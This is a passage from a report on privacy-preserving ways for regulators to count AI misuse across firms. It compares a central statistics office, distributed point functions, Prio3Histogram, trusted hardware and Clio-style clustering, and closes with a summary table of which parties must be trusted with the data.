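Unlike the two servers, an office like this could notice that a bank and a developer had both reported the same prompt, remove a false alarm, or ask a firm why its count of AI misuse had tripled. If it kept the individual records, it could also recount them when the categories changed. A few dozen firms could start reporting with ordinary spreadsheets.

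One office would hold everyone's records, so a single breach could expose them all. A legislature could later weaken the law, and firms in other countries might refuse to take part. The office could limit the damage by collecting only monthly tables and never the prompts, but it then couldn't find duplicates or recount anything.

### Where DPFs fit best

DPFs are best suited to counting exact strings from a long or secret list across many clients, which is a fairly narrow task. They need two independent operators and make most sense when people don't want to depend on one company's chips. If people are willing to trust a TEE, it could probably count the same list with less computation and less noise.

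DPFs are a poor fit for a short public list, where Prio3Histogram is simpler. They are also a poor fit for misuse that people keep rewording, and they add little when one developer already holds all the conversations and can publish a table.

Many regulators would do better to combine methods. They could use fixed categories for the monthly counts and run a Clio-style study a few times a year to find out what has changed within each category. If a study found rental scams, the regulator could make them a separate category and count them from the following month.

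| Need | Best first choice | Who must be trusted with the data | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short fixed list | A plain table for one developer, or Prio3Histogram for many clients | The developer, or at least one of two servers | Developers publish tables, and Firefox has used two-server counts for years |
| A long or secret list of exact strings | DPFs | At least one of two servers | Research tests |
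| Unknown topics described in words | Clio-style clusters, with differential privacy if the topics are common | The company that holds the conversations | Three outside studies with Clio, and Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations |
| Totals across rival firms | A statistics office, or secret sharing of monthly totals if the firms trust no single office | The office, or at least one of two servers | US offshore safety reports for the office |
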